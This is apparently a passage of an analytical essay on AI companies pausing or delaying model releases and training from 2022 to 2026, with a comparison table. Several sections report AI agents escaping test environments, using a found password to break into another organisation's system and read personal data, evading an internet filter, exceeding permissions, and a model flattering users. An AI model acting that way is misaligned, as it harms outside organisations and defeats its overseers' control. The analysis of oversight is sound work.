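The useful facts about each case are what the company stopped and for how long, who recommended it, who decided, what triggered it and what the company gave up. The trigger matters most for the replacement test, because a written rule or a break-in pushes any leader towards the same answer. Without a trigger of that kind, the pause probably reflects somebody's judgement, though not necessarily the chief executive's. Worrying test results fall in between, because someone has to decide what they mean, as with the ambiguous password test.

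### Three companies hold back in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training its first chatbot, Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided not to release it because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. Anthropic kept testing Claude internally, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

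Anthropic offered the first Claude only to users it had approved, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* explains. It released Claude 2 to the general public on 11 July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT came out. TIME wrote that holding back had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but that this was "not totally clear-cut".

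Anthropic's decision delayed the race by three months at most, and possibly not at all. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT when they did. But Anthropic gained a reputation for caution, which made Amodei's later warnings more credible to people worried about AI safety.

This case looks the most like a single person's decision. No company had a safety framework yet, no model had misbehaved, and TIME names Amodei as the person who decided. But TIME relied on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees, so its account is largely Anthropic's own. His co-founders had left OpenAI with him and shared many of his worries, so one of them might have made the same decision in his place.

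OpenAI also held back its strongest model that year. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months making it safer, and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic opened Claude to approved users. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had built from an older model.

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but offered it only in a restricted trial. After ChatGPT appeared, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had more to lose than a small company if a chatbot gave false answers. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA. Google had been cautious more to protect its reputation than to prevent a catastrophe, so this barely counts as a pause decision.

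Three companies under three very different leaders all held something back, and all three offered a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch. The leaders seem to have influenced which company went first, but after OpenAI did, competition largely determined how long the others waited.

### Short delays for more testing

In February 2025 a trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was about to release, might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic held the release for about ten days while its testers worked urgently to find out whether the result was real, TIME reported a year later. The company then concluded that the model was safe enough to release under its existing safeguards. Its safety framework would otherwise have required stronger ones. The framework gave the decision to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but what either of them said is not public.

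Altman himself announced a similar delay in July 2025. He wrote that OpenAI would postpone a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it needed to run more safety tests and nobody could take the weights back afterwards. During those tests, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model stayed below the "High" threshold. This is one of the few cases where outsiders know what the group did. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

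Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025 but held back Deep Think, a mode that lets the model reason for longer. *AI Roundup 147* says Deep Think arrived in early December "after delays for safety evaluations".

These delays lasted days or weeks and cost very little, so they are weak evidence of how worried the leaders who allowed them were.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first. The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* reports that Anthropic added 150 organisations on 2 June. A week later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same generation with safeguards against misuse.

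Anthropic stated in its safety report on Mythos that its safety framework had not required it to limit the model's release, so the decision rested on somebody's judgement about test results. Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. If so, this is the only case here in which the trust is known to have influenced a model's release. Encouragement is weaker than a veto, however, and the trustees may have strengthened a decision that Amodei had already made.

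*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which is his own estimate of his company's loss. The title of The Information's article suggests that Mythos was also expensive, so a general release might have earned less than its abilities would imply.

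The restriction also leaked. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### After the break-ins

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning in the summer after failures in its own tests. An error in cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model, given a task it could not complete, found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

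After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company decided it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August, Reuters reported, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

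OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began offering it to selected customers two days later. It gave only a small group of testers the model's full hacking abilities. A written rule mattered, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. But people at OpenAI still had to judge that the model might be Critical and decide that blocking some of its abilities made the rest safe to sell.

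On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools such as web browsers. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to this escape, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

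The September pause restricted both training and internal use. It probably did not affect pretraining, because a model does not use tools while learning to predict text. OpenAI ordered the pause and would also decide when to end it, since it said it would resume once it was confident that it had better safeguards.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns, and the head of safety systems, rather than Altman, explained the decision publicly.

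OpenAI's rules gave the Safety Advisory Group, Altman and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee each a part in such a decision, but what any of them did is not public. Altman may have accepted the group's advice or left the matter to the head of safety systems. The committee may instead have overridden him and stopped a release he wanted, which would be its first known use of that power. The first two explanations seem more likely, because OpenAI leaks a great deal and such a confrontation would be hard to hide.

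### Google, Meta and xAI

Google announced its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and restricted access at first. In late October thezvi noted that Argon was still in its evaluation period and thought it was almost certainly much weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest general model. If he was right, Google gave up less by waiting than a company with the best model would have. Outsiders do not know who at Google imposed the restriction or whether a threshold in its safety framework required it.

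Zuckerberg has said that he held back Meta's Muse model himself, but the danger remains unclear. The "safety and security" work he mentioned could mean anything from protecting customers' data to keeping the model under control.

xAI does not seem to have publicly delayed a training run or a model on safety grounds. Its nearest equivalent came in January 2026, after users of its chatbot Grok had made sexualised pictures of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator opened an investigation. xAI first limited the image tool to paying customers and then blocked edits that undressed real people. It was repairing a product after public harm, under pressure from governments, so the case does not appear in the table below.

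### The delay Anthropic disclosed twice

Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining on 30 November, but Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV reported this as a pause in training, although the run had apparently not begun. Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as describing the same delay, and the dates fit.

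The earlier disclosure helps with the doubt raised on LessWrong about whether outsiders could tell a real pause from a normal gap between runs. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But only Anthropic knows the original November date, and it alone will judge whether its safety work is good enough for the run to start in January.

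The prospectus also shows that the decision came before Anthropic listed its shares and before the November press reports of unease among its staff. A majority of a company's directors must sign the prospectus, so by 26 October most of Anthropic's board had formally accepted a document disclosing the delay. Their signatures are evidence that they knew about the delay, but not that they made the decision. Nobody has said publicly whether Amodei, the founders together, the board's safety committee or the trustees first proposed it.

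The prospectus gave the risk of theft as the reason, while the essay also cited improving the model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, build heavily restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begin checking whether major changes to its training methods would make models harder to monitor.

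The delay is smaller than the headlines implied. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei conceded in the essay's notes that smaller research projects would continue and make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic still had new products to sell, having released Opus 5.5 in September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. It held back general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

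A rough calculation suggests that the delay was still not trivial. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole company had stopped for six weeks, it would have lost about as much progress as it made in twelve weeks the year before, or eight to eighteen weeks over the full range. Only one part of the work stopped, so the loss was smaller, by an amount nobody outside Anthropic can calculate.

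Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on 30 November, according to WPXI, but the rise is almost no evidence of what investors think a pause costs. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones is even harder to check. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and the company decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge that distinction, but he did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log. Anthropic wrote the rule for itself, so its managers can also drop it.

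### The cases side by side

"Not public" means that outsiders have no good evidence. "Test results" includes delays to finish testing.

| Case | What stopped, and for how long | Who recommended it | Who decided | Trigger | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Release, over six months | Not public | Amodei | Judgement | Probably billions of dollars |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release, about six months | Not public | Not public | Judgement | Small, since OpenAI had ChatGPT |
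| Google's LaMDA, 2022–23 | Public release, until Bard | Not public | Not public, though Pichai defended it | Judgement | OpenAI took the lead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Release, about ten days | Not public | Not public | Test results | Small |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Release, about three weeks | Not public | Not public, though Altman announced it | Test results | Small |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2025 | Release, a few weeks | Not public | Not public | Test results | Small |
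| Muse, 2026 | Release, a few months | Not public | Zuckerberg | Safety and security work | Not public |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release, about four months | Trustees reportedly encouraged it | Not public | Test results | Part of a lead of several months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All customer use, about 18 days | Officials, after a report from Amazon | White House | Government order | Lost sales |
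| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Full release | Officials | Government | Government pressure | Not public |
| Anthropic's riskier training, summer 2026 | Some training and outside tests, several weeks | Not public | Not public | Incident | Not public |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Some training for two weeks, the largest run until 28 August | Not public | Not public | Incident and rule | Not public |
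| Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | Public access, open-ended | Not public | Not public | Rule | Some customers |
| OpenAI's tool use, September 2026 | Training, tests and use of top models with tools, open-ended | Not public | Not public | Incident | Not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release, shelved | Researchers raised concerns | Not public | Test results | A planned October launch |
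| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | General release, at least several weeks | Not public | Not public | Not public | Probably small |
| Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | Start of pretraining, at least six weeks | Not public | Not public, though Amodei announced it | Judgement | Some of its lead |

Outsiders can identify who made the decision in only two of the seventeen cases. In both, the main evidence comes from the leader or his company, and both men had reasons to want the credit. In two more, the government decided. In the other thirteen, formal rules, where they exist, show who was supposed to decide, and public announcements usually show who was willing to be associated with the decision.

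Eleven of the cases date from 2026. This fits the prediction that companies copy each other, but models also became more dangerous that year and journalists paid more attention.

### Which pauses depended on the leader

Amodei opposed the Fable suspension, but any chief executive of an American company would probably have obeyed the government's order, so replacing him would probably not have prevented it. He may have had some choice over how to comply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. It probably had no quick way of checking which customers were foreign.

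The pauses after the break-ins also look fairly impersonal, since Altman and Amodei are very different leaders and each stopped part of his company's training after its models attacked outside organisations. But an incident alone does not seem to force a company to pause. Google's and Meta's models also broke into other companies, and neither company is known to have paused training as a result. KTVU lists Google's three break-ins, which happened in May during a test of Gemini's hacking skills.

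Two facts weaken that comparison. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found them in a public repository in the other two. OpenAI was bound to be more alarmed. Google disclosed its break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, so it could have paused some training in the summer without telling anyone.

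After an incident, leaders still had to decide how much to stop and when to restart. OpenAI resumed its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, and a little over three weeks later another agent escaped. A more cautious leader might have waited longer, but Anthropic also restarted most of its training within weeks, so the pressure to resume seems to have been strong at both companies.

No one at Meta could have overruled Zuckerberg to release Muse sooner, so the decision to delay it was his. But another chief executive who found serious security problems in an unfinished product might well have delayed it too, so Zuckerberg's dominance may not have changed the outcome. We know too little about those problems to say whether he was unusually careful or did what any competent manager would.

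The restriction of Mythos is a better candidate for a case in which a leader made a difference, because Anthropic's rules did not require it and the company risked losing its lead. Five months later OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, and Google then restricted Argon. We would expect this order if it takes an unusual leader to go first but more ordinary leaders can follow. Other companies do not always follow, however. In 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back Claude.

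OpenAI had kept GPT-2, a much weaker model, from the public for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. Amodei led the research team that built it, and Bertrand and Schoar's method would suggest that he took a personal habit of withholding models to Anthropic. The habit may instead have belonged to OpenAI or to the researchers who worked there together, since OpenAI also held back GPT-4 after he left.

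The November delay is the hardest case to judge. It is the only case here in which a company put off pretraining, and nothing forced Anthropic to do it. Its safety framework did not require a delay, because the company had dropped its pledge to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI published its own essay the same day but did not announce a similar delay.

Protecting model weights from thieves is also good for shareholders, so a purely commercial chief executive who had just found thousands of security problems might have waited too. Many of Anthropic's staff were also worried, and four of Amodei's co-founders had signed the July letter about slowing AI development. Another co-founder would probably have delayed as well, but the head of a rival laboratory might not have. If so, the delay depended more on the group that runs Anthropic than on Amodei alone.

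In his essay, quoted by thezvi, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The cases of the first Claude and Mythos support his claim. But in its prospectus, as thezvi reads it, Anthropic treated slowing down as something the whole industry has to do together, even though it was already delaying a run on its own. The most likely explanation is that its leaders will accept a delay of weeks or a few months alone, but not a much longer one.

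### Pauses that companies rejected

Outsiders rarely hear about proposed pauses that a leader refused. The known cases come mostly from leaks, lawsuits and companies' explanations after something went wrong.

In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date. The Washington Post reported that the company had planned the launch party before its testers knew whether the model was safe. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers felt an update to the same model behaved slightly oddly, but the company released it because users in trials had liked it. ChatGPT then flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision. It is not public whether Altman heard the objections in either case.

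A company can also change the rule that would have required a delay. In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, because testers had found that it might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had still not published the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define the fourth level's thresholds. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have had to hold Opus 4 back until it kept its promise, but nobody is known to have proposed doing so.

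This record excludes some delays that resemble pauses because no safety reason was given for them. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by that November Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked the delay to disappointing results across the industry. A company could easily describe such a delay as caution afterwards, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

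Because refusals to pause are missing from the record, leaders look more alike than they are. Suppose two leaders each consider pausing ten times, and the cautious one pauses eight times and the bold one twice. If outsiders hear about every pause but only one refusal in six, on average they will see the cautious leader pause in 96% of the cases they know about and the bold one in 60%. The apparent gap is 36 percentage points, while the real gap is 60.

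Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic reported its break-ins after its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, while Google reported its own after a newspaper asked about them. Anthropic and OpenAI account for thirteen of the seventeen cases, partly because they had the most alarming incidents and partly because they talk about them more. If a manager at Alphabet or SpaceX rejected a researcher's warning in 2026, the table would not show it.

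Embedded evaluators could fill some of this gap, since they may be present when a leader refuses to pause, but the public might not find out. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.
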